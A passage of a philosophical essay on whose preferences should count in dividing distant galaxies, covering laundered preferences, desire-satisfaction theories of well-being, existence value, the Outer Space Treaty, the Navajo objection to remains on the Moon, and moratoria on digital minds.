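In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill had excluded some of the same preferences for a different reason. He argued that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, and that taking offence at somebody's conduct does not make it harmful. He thought a person's feeling for his own opinion and the feeling of someone offended by it were no more equal than an owner's desire to keep his purse and a thief's desire to take it. Critics had long said that Mill's principle conflicts with utilitarianism, because enough offended people might outweigh the person who offends them. Dworkin claimed that the conflict disappears once utilitarians count only personal preferences. But Mill's test concerns harm. It would give no weight to disgust at digital minds, but it would allow people to stop the creation of digital minds that suffer, if such minds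 can suffer at all.

The economist John Harsanyi, whom Chang discusses at length, removed what he called antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, from the sum. He held that utilitarian ethics rests on general goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another. He excluded the hostile part of a malicious person's personality from the moral community, but not the person. Harsanyi at first kept altruistic preferences in the sum, but later endorsed Dworkin's view that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences. This change makes a large difference in the case of space, because his earlier rule could allow all three of the recurring examples. A person can object to hedonium, want wild galaxies or oppose digital minds without wishing anyone ill.

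Harsanyi also thought that the preferences that count are those people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. Under that test, a veto on digital minds would lose its weight if it rested on a factual mistake, such as a false belief that these minds would endanger humans, whether the preference behind it was external or personal.

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought utilitarians could manage without any filter. He argued that no actual Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews was strong enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang answers that large numbers can make up for weak desires. Suppose each victim of a persecution loses 10,000 times as much as each persecutor gains. Persecution then produces a net gain once there are more than 10,000 persecutors for each victim. If officials discounted the persecutors' satisfaction by 99%, the threshold would rise to a million, but with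 eight billion people alive, sacrificing several thousand of them could still produce a net gain. Chang therefore thinks that officials should ignore such preferences completely.

Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), reprinted a 1986 essay that gave this kind of filtering its usual name, "laundering preferences". He proposed filtering preferences before they are added up. As Chang quotes him, he argued that choosing to decide things by adding up preferences already affects which preferences can count. Someone who adds up preferences out of respect for the people who have them cannot consistently include a preference that denies that respect. This argument is close to Dworkin's idea of logical space but requires less, because the preference only has to conflict with the reason for using the method, not with utilitarianism as a complete theory.

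All these filters conflict with welfarism, the view that only the amount of well-being matters in judging how good a situation is. Sen and Williams (1982) point out in *Utilitarianism and beyond* that anyone who values personal preferences above external ones has rejected that view. In their example, Mr A would rather not read a certain book but wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. To call his stronger desire less important, one has to consider where the satisfaction comes from as well as how much there is.

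Many impartialists find this consequence unacceptable, and they have little need to accept it. A total utilitarian who measures well-being by pleasure can count the distress of eight billion objectors in full, because it would be tiny compared with the well-being of all future digital minds. People trying to find terms that both sides can accept need Dworkin's argument most.

### What survives

Chang keeps Dworkin's exclusion but gives up the claim that counting external preferences is contradictory. He asks which preferences an ideal observer who cared equally about everyone would consider. This observer would disregard malice and would not let anyone impose a moral view on others against their will. The observer would also disregard favouritism towards friends or one's own group, even when it isn't based on a theory. This excludes the preferences of Sarah's admirers, which the argument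 from logical space did not cover.

Chang also corrects Dworkin on personal preferences with moral roots. Dworkin would not have counted an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others could have more, because the wish depends on a view about others. Chang points out that if environmentalists enjoy recycling for moral reasons, officials following Dworkin's rule would have to ignore their satisfaction and might even discourage them from recycling. He argues that it is better to let people's moral beliefs shape what they want for themselves and to exclude those beliefs only when they are about how other people should live. A wish not to come across pornography would then count, but a wish that nobody else should read it in private would not. By the same reasoning, people who want no digital minds in their own share of space, or who want to live only among humans, have preferences that count,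 and the generous-share compromise can satisfy them.

The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker, whom Chang cites, would use a narrower filter, excluding an external preference only if it denies the equal worth of persons. This would allow most objections to hedonium and any veto motivated by concern for digital minds. It would also allow the belief that only heterosexual relationships are moral, since a person can believe that without thinking anyone has less worth. Baker's filter is therefore too weak for anyone who thinks such a belief should not help decide what the law forbids.

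Only Chang's version of Dworkin's argument survives, and it rests on a moral premise rather than on logic or arithmetic. If people's wants count because everyone matters equally, then nobody should get less because others think less of them or of how they wish to live. Hart showed that a person can reject the second half of that premise without despising anyone, so the argument will not persuade everybody. For those who accept the premise, it gives a good reason to ignore a veto that assumes digital minds matter less than humans. It also gives them a reason to ignore an objection to hedonium that amounts to scorn for another person's idea of the good.

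Dworkin's argument gives much less reason to exclude the wish for wild galaxies. Someone who finds untouched stars beautiful need not favour one group of people over another or hold any moral theory about how others should live. Chang's rule might still exclude the wish, because honouring it would restrict what other owners do. But that would rest on the principle that owners should control what is theirs, not on equal concern, and nobody yet owns the distant galaxies.

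## The case for counting them: preferences about places one will never see

Someone who wants distant galaxies left wild can set aside the dispute about equality and argue more simply that their life goes worse if other people build over those galaxies, as it would if they lost a friend or a job. On this view, anyone adding up people's interests should include the loss. The argument holds only if events a billion light years away can harm a person on Earth who never hears of them, as one of the main theories of well-being implies.

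### Being worse off without knowing it

The desire-satisfaction theory, in the simplest form defined in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014), holds that getting what we want is good for us in itself, and that wanting something that never comes about is bad for us. *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* (Lukas 2010) gives a precise version, in which the value of a person's life is the total strength of their fulfilled desires minus the total strength of their frustrated ones. Suppose someone's desires for themselves have a combined strength of 90 and are all fulfilled, and they also want, with a strength of 10, nobody ever to build hedonium. Their life is worth 100 if nobody does and 80 if somebody does.

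"Satisfaction" here means only that the world is the way the person wants it. The person need not feel satisfied or learn how things turned out. Lukas's examples include a wish that people in the 29th century flourish and a wish about the chemical composition of a distant star. A preference about a distant galaxy is therefore an ordinary case for this theory.

The main reason to accept such a theory is that its chief rival, hedonism, has trouble with deception. Lukas retells a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a businessman lives happily because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. His wife actually hates him, his children despise him and his colleagues mock him behind his back. Hedonists have to call his life excellent for him, since it is full of pleasure. Many people think it is a bad life, and a desire theorist can explain this by saying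 that he wanted real love and respect and got neither. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a similar example, of a person whose reputation is ruined by a slander they never hear about. If these two people can be harmed by things they don't know about, it is hard to see why distance should rule out harm, since hedonium in another galaxy changes a person's experience no more than an unheard slander in the next town does.

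### Existence value

Public policy already gives weight to some preferences people have about places they will never visit, though economists once left such preferences out of their calculations. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf 2016) traces the change. In the early twentieth century, the forester Gifford Pinchot wanted Americans to manage nature for the greatest good of the greatest number, while the naturalist John Muir wanted wilderness kept for its own sake. When San Francisco asked to dam the Hetch Hetchy valley in Yosemite, Pinchot admitted that people loved the wild valley but gave their feelings no role in the decision, and the city built the dam.

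The economist John Krutilla began on Pinchot's side of this divide. A 1958 study he co-wrote on Snake River dams treated the appeal of wilderness as separate from economic efficiency, but his "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967) dropped that separation. It argued that if people care that a grand landscape or a rare species exists, its "mere existence" is part of their real income, and a developer who destroys it makes them poorer. Economists now use "existence value" for the value people place on a thing's existence, apart from any use they make of it. *Celebrating John Krutilla*, in the magazine Resources, gives the example of a clear view over the Grand Canyon, which matters to people who may never go there. Krutilla's argument requires only that some people want a species such as the rattlesnake to survive, whereas Muir had defended rattlesnakes as good for themselves.

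According to *How Much Is God Worth?*, a critical study from the think tank CEI, economists in the 1980s were using existence value to estimate the benefits of government projects and the damages that polluters owed. In 1993 a panel of leading economists, convened by the American government's ocean agency, accepted the concept provided that users took great care to prevent its misuse. How well anyone can measure existence value is a separate and much disputed question.

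In a short article for Resources, Krutilla (1967) also warned against counting such wishes by letting the majority decide each case separately. If most people prefer lakes for water-skiing and a few prefer wild rivers for canoeing, the majority will win at every river until no wild ones are left. He proposed looking at all the rivers together and giving each taste a portion that reflects how many people have it and how strongly. Applied to space, this would give people who want wild galaxies a reserve of some size but would not give anyone a veto.

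Krutilla had two further reasons for leaning towards preservation, and both are weaker in space. The first is that people can develop a wild place later but cannot restore a developed one, so waiting keeps both options open. Waiting does the same for a galaxy for a long time, but the expansion of space will eventually carry the most distant galaxies out of reach, and then the impartialist's loss is permanent too. The second is that technology keeps finding substitutes for raw materials, but nobody can manufacture a substitute for a unique canyon. Most galaxies are not unique in that way, since many of those within reach are much alike. The ecologist Aldo Leopold, whom Krutilla admired, compared wilderness to six vacant lots where neighbourhood children play ball. He thought building on the first five might count as development, but building on the sixth would be stupid. The comparison supports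 keeping some galaxies wild, but gives little support to keeping nearly all of them wild.

A larger gap in the argument is that existence value measures what people want and would give something up for, which does not establish that their lives go worse when they don't get it. Krutilla wrote that the loss of a species causes some people "acute distress", and distress is bad for a person on any plausible theory. But the distress comes from believing that the species is gone. Someone who wants the Andromeda galaxy left wild would not suffer if hedonists filled it without their knowledge, but would suffer if they wrongly believed this had happened.

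The example of wills has the same weakness. Nagel suggests that an executor who follows a dead person's wishes does that person some good, and the desire-satisfaction theory can explain how. But living people have plenty of reason to keep honoring wills even if the dead cannot be harmed, because doing so lets them plan for their families and rely on promises.

### The stranger on the train

Most philosophers think that the simple theory counts too much. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. If every desire counts, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he found implausible. Philosophers call this the scope problem, because people desire many things that don't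 seem to affect their own well-being.

Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, shows that the oddity doesn't depend on Parfit's never hearing the news. Suppose Parfit goes on hoping for years and then learns of the recovery. He may be pleased, but it still seems wrong to say that the recovery itself, as distinct from his pleasure, benefited him.

Lukas accepts the conclusion that others find absurd. On his theory, the combination of Parfit's wanting the stranger to recover and the stranger's recovering is good for Parfit, though the recovery alone is not. Lukas also accepts that his own life would go better if Napoleon's favourite colour was blue, provided he wanted it to be. He aims only to persuade people who already like desire theories that they need not give up those theories because of such cases. Anyone else is more likely to count the Napoleon example against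 the theory.

In *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, Overvold (1980) raised a related difficulty for theories that equate a person's interest with what they most want to do, all things considered. *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* lists Overvold's three conditions for self-sacrifice. The act must be voluntary, the person must expect it to reduce their well-being, and they must have had an alternative that they correctly believed would serve their interests better. Suppose a well-informed woman gives away her fortune to keep some galaxies wild, because she wants that more than anything the money could buy. On these theories, no alternative would have served her interests better, so her gift does not count as self-sacrifice.

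Defenders of the simple theory can reply that a life contains many desires at different times. Her wish to make the gift may have a strength of 10. If she then spends twenty years missing comforts she can no longer afford, with a strength of 1 each year, the gift fulfils a desire of strength 10 but frustrates desires with a total strength of 20, so it was a sacrifice after all. But this reply fails if her desire about the galaxies remains her strongest throughout her life, because the theory then implies that the gift made her better off, however poor and uncomfortable it left her.

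### Three ways to narrow the theory

A desire theorist can avoid these results by counting only some desires. Overvold suggested counting a desire only if its object logically requires the person to be alive at the time. This excludes the stranger's recovery and the state of distant galaxies. But as Barrett notes, it includes a wish to do one's duty at great personal cost, because nobody can do their duty without existing. It also includes desires reworded in the way Chang described, since nobody can live in a universe without hedonium unless they are alive. Brandt, in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, finds the restriction counterintuitive and rejects desire theories of well-being altogether.

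The version Parfit called the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life, has an answer to the rewording. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut. Nobody would call that a real change in Confucius. Similarly, an exile who can never contact his children might say he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well. Parfit replies that this is really a desire about the children. By the same reasoning, a desire to live in a universe without hedonium is a desire about hedonium.

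Barrett proposes that a thing is good for a person to the extent that they want it for their own sake. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and he could want it equally strongly in either case. Some desires, such as a desire that there be beauty in the world, may be for nobody's sake. On this view, a parent can still be worse off when a child is hurt, because people in close relationships want each other's lives to go well partly for their own sake. Parfit wanted the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery does not benefit Parfit.

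Neither Parfit nor Barrett discusses the use of distant galaxies, but their tests give fairly clear answers for the three recurring examples. People who object to hedonium are making a judgement about the universe that they do not hold for their own sake, so they are no worse off when a hedonist builds some. The same is true of someone who finds untouched stars beautiful. The wish that people like us should live among the stars is a little harder to classify, because some people identify with their descendants much as parents do with their children. Still, probably no one has such a relationship with people living millions of years from now.

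Whether a wish for no digital minds concerns the person's own good depends on the motive. A person who fears that the minds would suffer wants the ban for the minds' sake, and a person who thinks that making them is wrong in itself wants it for nobody's sake. Someone who dreads being surpassed wants the ban for their own sake, and Barrett's test would count that person as harmed. Parfit's test is less decisive here. A person's rank among all the minds in the universe might be a fact about their life, as their reputation is, or it might be no more about them than the cut cheek was about Confucius.

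### When a wish becomes a life's work

All these answers assume that the person has the wish but has not worked to fulfil it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that one of his strongest desires was that Venice never be destroyed. If a flood destroyed it after his death, the Success Theory would not imply that he had had a worse life. But if he had spent fifty years working to save the city, the theory would count the flood as bad for him, because his life's work would have been in vain. Lukas borrows a similar example from Feinberg, in which Judy spends thirty years building an institution that collapses a month before her death, and her friends hide the collapse from her. Many people feel that her life went worse than she believed.

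Any of the three people in the recurring examples could therefore gain a claim by making their wish a life's work. On the Success Theory, someone who spent fifty years campaigning against hedonium and failed would have a worse life because of that failure, even if the first hedonium appeared long after their death. A campaigner for wild galaxies would partly succeed if even a small reserve were kept, but a campaigner for a veto could not partly succeed.

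This exception is narrower than it looks. Parfit thought that both the claim about Venice and its denial were defensible. The effort also has to be substantial, since nobody would call someone's life a failure because a petition they once signed came to nothing. Impartialists can have a life's work too. If someone spends fifty years trying to make a galaxy of happy digital minds possible, a ban destroys that work just as thoroughly.

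Time is a further difficulty, because most of the cosmos is too far away for anyone to reach within a normal lifetime. Even at the speed of light, a trip to Andromeda would take about 2.5 million years. Parfit argued that if not knowing about a failure makes no difference to whether it is bad for someone, being dead makes no difference either, because death only ensures that the person never finds out. Barrett leans the other way, reasoning that a dead person no longer has the desire when events fulfil or frustrate it. If Barrett is right, almost nothing that happens in distant galaxies can be good or bad for people who live ordinary lifespans.

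The compromise might give people far longer lives, which would also give them time to change their minds. Parfit imagined losing interest in saving Venice after working toward it for fifty years, and asked whether he would still have reason to send money. He found it plausible that a person can rationally ignore a desire they gave up because their values changed. A person who opposes digital minds today may change their view several times before a spacecraft reaches Andromeda.

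### Adding up preferences or adding up what is good for people

Someone who believes in the restricted theories may still feel uneasy about ignoring what people want. The unease makes sense, because there are two ways to describe the people one hopes to help. One lists how strongly each person, if well informed, would prefer each possible future. The other lists how good each future would be for each person. The two lists would rank the futures alike for a purely selfish person, but they differ for most people, who care about things besides themselves.

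The argument for using the first list is that the second can turn help into imposition. Suppose an official can either double a wilderness lover's share or keep one more galaxy wild in their name. After careful thought, the person asks for the wild galaxy. The official doubles the share anyway, because that will make the person's life go better. The person is annoyed, with some reason, because the official claimed to act for their sake but overruled their request. The objection is especially strong for anyone who doubts that there are objective facts about what is good for people, since without such facts the official's list of good things reflects little more than the official's own preferences.

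Adding up preferences has worse problems, however. One is deciding whose preferences matter. A machine that feels nothing might still pursue a goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, in a way that looks just like having a preference. If preferences matter in themselves, the machine's would count, but if they matter only in beings that can feel, then their importance depends partly on something other than preference.

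The other problem, which Chang raised about persecution, is that large numbers can make up for weak desires. This can happen even when nobody is malicious. A creature might be in agony on a planet that all eight billion people now alive want left untouched. The crew of a passing spacecraft could relieve its pain, but only by disturbing the planet, and nobody on Earth would ever find out whether they did. If preferences add up, the crew should leave the creature in agony as long as each person's wish is, on average, more than one eight-billionth as strong as the creature's wish for relief.

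Harsanyi's exclusion of malicious preferences doesn't help here, because nobody wishes the creature any harm. Excluding preferences also gives up the method's main attraction, which was that whoever added up the preferences did not have to judge between them. The second list gives a more acceptable answer, because the creature's pain is very bad for the creature, while the state of the planet makes no difference to how well anyone's life on Earth goes, unless the planet is their life's work.

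### What follows if nobody is harmed

If the restricted theories are right, most people who object to how others use distant space are not harmed when others ignore their objection, so nobody owes them compensation on grounds of welfare. For the person who gave the rest of the cosmos a weight of 0.4, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.57 when others used that space as badly as possible. The 0.57 measures how much that person likes the outcome. On these theories, their well-being would still be 0.95, apart from any distress at the news. Someone who cared only about welfare could therefore say that the compromise had worked as promised.

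The wishes are still relevant. They affect what people will vote for or agree to, and respect for a person's will can be a reason to do as they ask even when it brings them no benefit. If a friend asks for a donation to charity instead of a birthday present, that is a good reason to donate, and a present would not make up for ignoring the request.

Unlike a sum of preferences, a reason based on respect doesn't have to grow with the number of people who share the wish, so it need not imply that billions of mild wishes outweigh one creature's agony. It is probably enough to justify keeping Mars wild, since an impartialist would lose almost nothing. But a ban on digital minds would take nearly everything from an impartialist and prevent whatever good lives those minds might have had. Respect for the objectors would have to outweigh both losses by itself, because there would be no harm to the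 objectors to count in favor of the ban.

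## The case for a common say over space: moral objections, reserves and vetoes

A person may object to hedonium without claiming that it would make her own life worse. She may think that somebody is about to do something pointless or wrong with a thing that belongs to nobody in particular, and want a say in the decision. On this view she is like a member of a housing cooperative that is deciding whether to pave its courtyard. A member can vote against paving without showing that it would harm her, and the others can't settle the matter by offering her a larger flat.

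Dworkin asked which desires officials should add up, and desire theorists ask which desires benefit a person when fulfilled. Someone with a say in a joint decision offers an opinion about what should happen, and the others owe her a hearing even if her life would go equally well either way. Supporters of this view have to explain why her objection is an opinion and not just another desire, and why distant galaxies should be a matter for joint decision.

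### Judgements and tastes

A moral objection to how a galaxy is used is a claim that can be right or wrong, so recording it as a dislike of a certain strength misdescribes it. Someone who calls a galaxy of hedonium worthless contradicts the hedonist, who thinks that nothing better could exist there, and at most one of them is right. By contrast, someone who dislikes coriander makes no mistake, and people who enjoy it don't prove her wrong. Treating the moral objection as a dislike is like deciding a trial by adding up how much each juror would enjoy a conviction, instead of asking the jurors whether the defendant did it.

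Forethought borrows a distinction from philosophers that helps to tell the two apart. A person who wants to promote the good *de dicto* wants whatever is best, and would change course if she learned that something else was better. A person who wants to promote it *de re* is attached to a particular thing she believes is good, and would stick with it regardless. An objection to hedonium is therefore a judgement if the objector would withdraw it once convinced that hedonium was valuable, and something closer to a taste if she would not. Forethought suspects that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on the good in this way senseless, or doubt that it would change their minds, or dislike what their more reflective selves concluded. If so, fewer objections are judgements in the full sense than the objectors would claim.

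The complaint about misdescription also depends for its full force on moral claims being true or false regardless of who makes them. On the simplest kind of subjectivism, one outcome is morally better than another just if the speaker prefers it. An objector who says "hedonium is worthless" would then be reporting a preference after all, and a hedonist who calls it wonderful would not be contradicting her. More refined subjectivists say an outcome is better if an idealised version of the speaker would prefer it. The objector can then be mistaken, but only about what she would think after enough reflection.

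If moral views can be right or wrong, people who want to decide together should try to find the right answer. Forethought notes that the best procedure for this may differ greatly from one designed to give everyone what they want. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote finds the right answer. If 10,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. That falls to about 2% if each voter is right only 49% of the time.

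But moral opinions are far from independent. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Millions of opinions that go back to one event provide little more evidence than a single opinion. A large majority against hedonium might therefore be very weak evidence that hedonium is worthless, particularly if few of those people have thought about the question for more than a minute.

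### What the advocates object to

The objection to hedonium is much older than the word. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates compares a life of constant pleasure without memory or thought to the life of a mollusc. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a modern version in *Value is Fragile* (2009), where he imagined a mind with nearly every human value except a dislike of monotony. It would spend the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again". He thought such a future would have lost almost everything worth having.

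Better technology makes this disagreement sharper. Forethought points out that people with different theories of well-being now agree on most practical steps, such as curing diseases, because good health helps people live well under nearly every theory. As engineers become able to optimise for a single theory, the lives they design under different theories will grow less alike. The hedonist's ideal life may become nearly undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences, and it may look worse to people who hold other theories as it gets closer to that ideal.

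Hedonists have an answer to Yudkowsky. Shulman and Bostrom describe boredom and tolerance as mechanisms that limit how much delight humans get from a repeated pleasure, and suggest that the makers of digital minds could weaken them. A mind that never got bored would not miss variety. Both sides can offer reasons for their view of whether boredom is only a mechanism or a sign that a repetitive life really is missing something. This supports the claim that they disagree about a judgement.

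Wishes for a human cosmos lead to a similar dispute. In what might be called the "humanity forever" view, a future run by AI successors would lack what people now care about, even if the successors reasoned carefully about ethics and did nothing a human would find offensive. The AI writer Daniel Faggella holds nearly the opposite view, that people should aim to build a "Worthy Successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that they would gladly let it decide the future of life in humanity's place. Both camps want to avoid an AI catastrophe but disagree about what should come afterwards. Someone in the first camp who only wants humans to carry on somewhere could accept the Milky Way and leave the rest to Faggella's successors, but someone who thinks human values should guide everything would reject any division of galaxies.

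The people who have proposed wilderness in space sound much more willing to negotiate. Elvis and Milligan treat their one-eighth limit as adjustable, and Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?* describes how it might change. The first settlers on Mars could agree to leave large parts of the planet alone. If the population later grew and needed more than an eighth of the surface, people could protect a greater share of the asteroid belt in exchange. Some places of great splendour or scientific interest, such as the canyon Valles Marineris, might stay off limits permanently. Milligan calls the principle "an invitation to dialogue", which suggests that he expects to share the decision with others.

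Some people want to protect places in space because of what humans did there, rather than because they are wilderness. The sites where the first astronauts landed on the Moon are an example, and few of those who want to protect them will ever go. David (2026), in *Can we protect historic sites on the moon*, reports that crashing old orbiters and rocket stages into the Moon is becoming an attractive way to dispose of them as traffic there increases, which is a problem for anyone who wants to preserve the landing sites.

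The best-known call to stop the creation of digital minds is also more modest than the veto in the third recurring example. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at or knowingly risks creating conscious experience in machines. Nobody yet has a good theory of what suffering is or which machines could undergo it, and software is easy to copy, so one mistake could multiply suffering enormously. The argument is especially strong for people who hold what Shulman and Bostrom call asymmetric views. On these views, there are powerful reasons not to create minds with terrible lives, even if existing humans must give up a lot to avoid it, and on some versions there is no reason to create happy ones.

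An impartialist loses almost nothing from a ban with an end date. The radius of the region that Ord describes shrinks by about one light year for every year that people wait, which puts three or four more galaxies out of reach. Even if Metzinger's moratorium began now and delayed all settlement until 2050, it would put fewer than 100 galaxies out of 20 billion out of reach. A thousand-year moratorium would put fewer than 4,000 out of reach. The impartialist would worry more that a temporary ban might never end. People alive now would have more to lose from a long ban than the impartialist would, since they might die before digital minds brought the wealth they are supposed to bring.

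Recent political demands about AI don't amount to a permanent veto either. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is strong public support. The signatories were worried about safety and control rather than digital suffering, but requiring public support is clearly a demand for a common say. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced the same year, would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. It would not stop anyone from making a digital mind, and it would make the law harder to use on behalf of one that could suffer.

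### The province of all mankind

People who want a common say have some support in international law. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of economic or scientific development, and makes that exploration and use "the province of all mankind". Article II bars countries from appropriating space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means.

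The rest of Article I weighs against a common say. Every state is free to explore and use space on an equal basis, without first asking the others. States also have free access to all areas of celestial bodies, which is hard to reconcile with a reserve that nobody may enter. The parties to the treaty are states, so individuals and peoples without their own state have a say only through some government.

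People can hold a thing in common in two ways. Anyone in a village may graze animals on an open common without permission, whereas joint owners of a house need each other's consent before one of them knocks down a wall. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), imagined two islanders, Able and Infirm, who jointly own all the land. Infirm cannot work, but can refuse to let Able farm, and so can bargain for part of the crop. Joint ownership gives power to people who would otherwise have none. But if any one of eight billion joint owners could refuse, it's hard to see how anybody would ever use anything. The treaty makes space much more like the village common, and an acceptable common say would have to lie somewhere between the two.

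The treaty helps objectors more on the question of ownership. The generous-share compromise divides the cosmos into shares, and under Article II no country can claim a galaxy and then hand it to its citizens. To set up such shares lawfully, governments would first have to agree on new rules, and they could then attach conditions on how owners use their shares. This argument applies the treaty to a case its drafters did not have in mind, and its force is limited because someone can use up a place without owning it. The Space Review's *The intersection of cultural beliefs and mythos with non-governmental space activities* gives the example of a company that harvests ice at the lunar south pole and sells it, as American law allows. By the same reasoning, a hedonist might convert all the matter in a galaxy without claiming sovereignty over any of it.

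### Ashes on the Moon

The Navajo Nation has demanded a say over what others do in space. In 1998 NASA launched the probe Lunar Prospector carrying some of the geologist Eugene Shoemaker's ashes, and later deliberately crashed it near the Moon's south pole. The Moon is a deity in Navajo tradition and has a place in creation stories and ceremonies. Albert Hale, then the Navajo president, objected. NASA apologised and promised to consult tribes before authorising any more missions to the Moon with human remains.

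In December 2023 a later president, Buu Nygren, wrote to NASA and the Department of Transportation, asking them to delay Peregrine, a lander that the company Astrobotic planned to launch on 8 January, and to consult the Navajo. Besides five NASA payloads, Peregrine would carry human remains for Celestis and Elysium Space, two firms that offer memorials in space. According to Native News Online, the Coalition of Large Tribes, which represents more than 50 tribes, joined the request for consultation.

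The Navajo Nation's *Statement on human remains to be sent to moon* contains two demands, the second stronger than the first. Nygren wrote that the Nation did not oppose science or space exploration and wanted "meaningful consultation and dialogue", which is a claim to be heard. He also wrote that "the moon is not a place for human remains", which is a veto on one use of the moon.

SpacePolicyOnline's *Biden Administration to Consult with Navajo About Human Remains on the Moon* reports NASA's position that Peregrine was a commercial mission and that the agency had no control over what other customers put on it. The administration agreed to talk, but a last-minute White House meeting settled nothing, as The Space Review later recounted, and the rocket took off as planned. Peregrine then leaked fuel and never reached the Moon.

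A month after the launch, Nygren and the Speaker of the Navajo Council, Crystalyne Curley, met the head of NASA, Bill Nelson. According to the Navajo Nation's account, *Navajo President Buu Nygren, Navajo Council Speaker Crystalyne Curley urge protection*, Nygren made a narrower request than before. He said the Nation opposed using federal money to support burials that affect Native cultures, and asked that tribes take part in the process. NASA was willing to review its policies but would not make a firm commitment before a legal review.

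Charles Chafer, the co-founder of Celestis, rejected the objection. "No one, and no religion, owns the moon", he told reporters, according to *NASA responds to Navajo Nation's request to delay private mission*. In SpaceNews, he explained that each capsule holds one or two grams of ashes or a DNA sample and stays sealed in a container on the lander. He wrote that many cultures have held the oceans sacred, but none has asked for a worldwide ban on burial at sea. He also argued that a ban could only be temporary, because once people live on the Moon some of them will die there. Chafer thought a ban would subject lawful missions to one culture's religious test and infringe Americans' freedom of worship.

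His last point is the most serious, because the families who buy these flights have convictions too. Chafer wrote that many of them believe a mission consecrates or fulfils their faith. That makes it hard to accept his other claim, that his industry has never let religious beliefs dictate what people do in space. The Revealer's *Cosmic Consecration, Cosmic Desecration* calls that claim false. Whether the government allows or forbids the ashes to land, it acts on some people's beliefs about the Moon and against other people's. With a common say, somebody would have listened to both sides before the companies signed their contracts, even though the decision would not have been neutral. The Navajo had a particular reason to expect a hearing, since NASA had promised one, though the agency could reply that it had not chosen the payload.

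The critical article in The Space Review finds the Navajo's legal case weak. Nygren's letter cited a federal guide to sacred sites that mentions celestial bodies, but the passage is about places on Earth from which people view the sky. The article gives more weight to the risk that other governments could use the same kind of objection in bad faith. The Moon is also important in Chinese tradition, as the home of the goddess Chang'e and the Jade Rabbit. In the article's hypothetical case, China complains of an insult to its culture to delay an American mission to the lunar ice until its own has arrived. Nobody has done this yet, but the example shows a difficulty in giving sincere moral objections more weight than tastes, since a government or a person can present almost any interest as a moral objection.

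An impartialist could easily have granted the Navajo their full veto, because it concerned one use of one celestial body and would have burdened only a few families and two small companies.

### Majorities, utopians and minds without a vote

If every living person has a say, somebody still has to decide how many votes it takes to stop a project. Forethought's warning about majorities is most serious here. Suppose 99 people each prefer a galaxy without hedonium with a strength of 1, and one person wants hedonium there with a strength of 110. Adding up preferences favours the one person by 110 to 99. But if the group votes on whether hedonium is worthless, strength of feeling doesn't count, and that person loses by 99 to 1. So people who insist that their objections are judgements remove a protection that minorities would have if all views counted only as preferences. They could restore some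 of it by requiring a very large majority for a ban, or by limiting the common say to part of the cosmos.

Robert Nozick had a more basic objection to such bans. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people disagree so much about the best way to live that no single community could be ideal for all of them. He proposed a framework in which people could found, join and leave communities of any kind, as long as none imposed its vision on the others. He sorted utopians by how they would treat people who disagree. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone into one pattern of community, missionary utopians would only try to persuade everyone to adopt it, and existential utopians would be content if it existed somewhere. Nozick thought that his framework suited existential utopians best, that missionary utopians could also accept it, and that there was no point in trying to satisfy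 the imperialists.

The generous-share compromise looks like Nozick's framework on a larger scale. Nozick would call a person who wants the Milky Way to stay human an existential utopian, and one who argues against hedonium without trying to ban it a missionary. He would call someone who wants a particular use of space to occur nowhere an imperialist, along with an impartialist who would take every galaxy if he could, even to do great good with them. Neither of these imperialists can complain that the compromise treats him worse than the other.

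This reply is persuasive about hedonium but less so about minds that might suffer. Nozick's communities are entitled to their freedom because people choose to live in them and can leave. He admitted that children were a harder case. Digital minds would be harder still, because their makers would decide what they want as well as where they live. Forethought points out that makers could design them to enjoy a kind of servitude and never complain about it, even though it might still be bad. An outsider who objects on behalf of such minds is closer to a neighbour who reports that someone is beating a child than to someone forcing her own way of life on others.

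If the veto instead rests on a low opinion of digital minds, it conflicts with two principles that Shulman and Bostrom take from earlier work by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination extends this to beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Anyone who accepts both must reject the idea that a mind matters less because it runs on silicon or because somebody built it. A species might still claim the right to favour its own members, as countries favour their own citizens. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar claims to justify oppression, and ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. They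 add that many digital minds would be so unlike humans that treating them differently could be fair even under the two principles.

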